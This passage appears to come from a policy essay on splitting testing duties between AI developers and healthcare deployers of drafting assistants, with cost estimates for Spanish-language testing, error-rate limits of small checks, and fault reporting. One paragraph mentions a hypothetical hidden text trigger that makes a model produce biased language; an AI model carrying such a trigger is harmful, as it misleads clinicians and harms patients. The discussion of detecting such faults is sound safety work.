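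With four new versions in the first year, testing would take roughly 280 hours, while answering all 12,000 messages by hand takes about 500 hours. The drafts might not save much of that time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which doctors with AI drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. At this volume, the group would need faster or better replies to justify using the assistant. A group with 60,000 Spanish messages would need the same 280 hours of testing, but answering its messages by hand would take 2,500 hours.

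Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and smaller ones are more likely to trust vendors' assurances, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). A clinic with 600 Spanish messages a year could answer them all in about 25 hours, so it could never justify the full test. It could instead rely on a shared Spanish test and have two people grade 60 of its own replies, which takes ten hours. Even if none of the 60 had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 5%. The local check would catch a wrong emergency number in the instructions, but the clinic should not present the check as proof that the model is safe.

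### What belongs with the developer

Some faults are too rare for one deployer to find. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in 20,000 replies, the hospital group would see it less than once a year. A developer with 100 such customers could receive about 60 reports a year if the customers recognised and reported the fault. Deployers that have a duty to test should therefore also have a duty to report serious errors to the developer, and the developer should warn its other customers.

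Testing a model on four hundred patient messages would also not show whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or reveal a fault that appears only with an unusual input. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a rare fragment of text that triggers biased language when it occurs many times in one patient's notes. Developers can search for such triggers across many uses and can examine the model's internal workings, which most customers cannot see.

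*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes why neither developers nor deployers can do everything. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

Some of the work of testing a model in a new language can be shared, and some must be done at each site. If 100 hospital groups each spent 95 hours testing the same model in Spanish, they would spend 9,500 hours in total and find many of the same faults. The developer or a shared service could test each version's Spanish medical replies once and publish the error counts. Each group would then need to check only what differs on site, such as its instructions, its records and the way its patients write.
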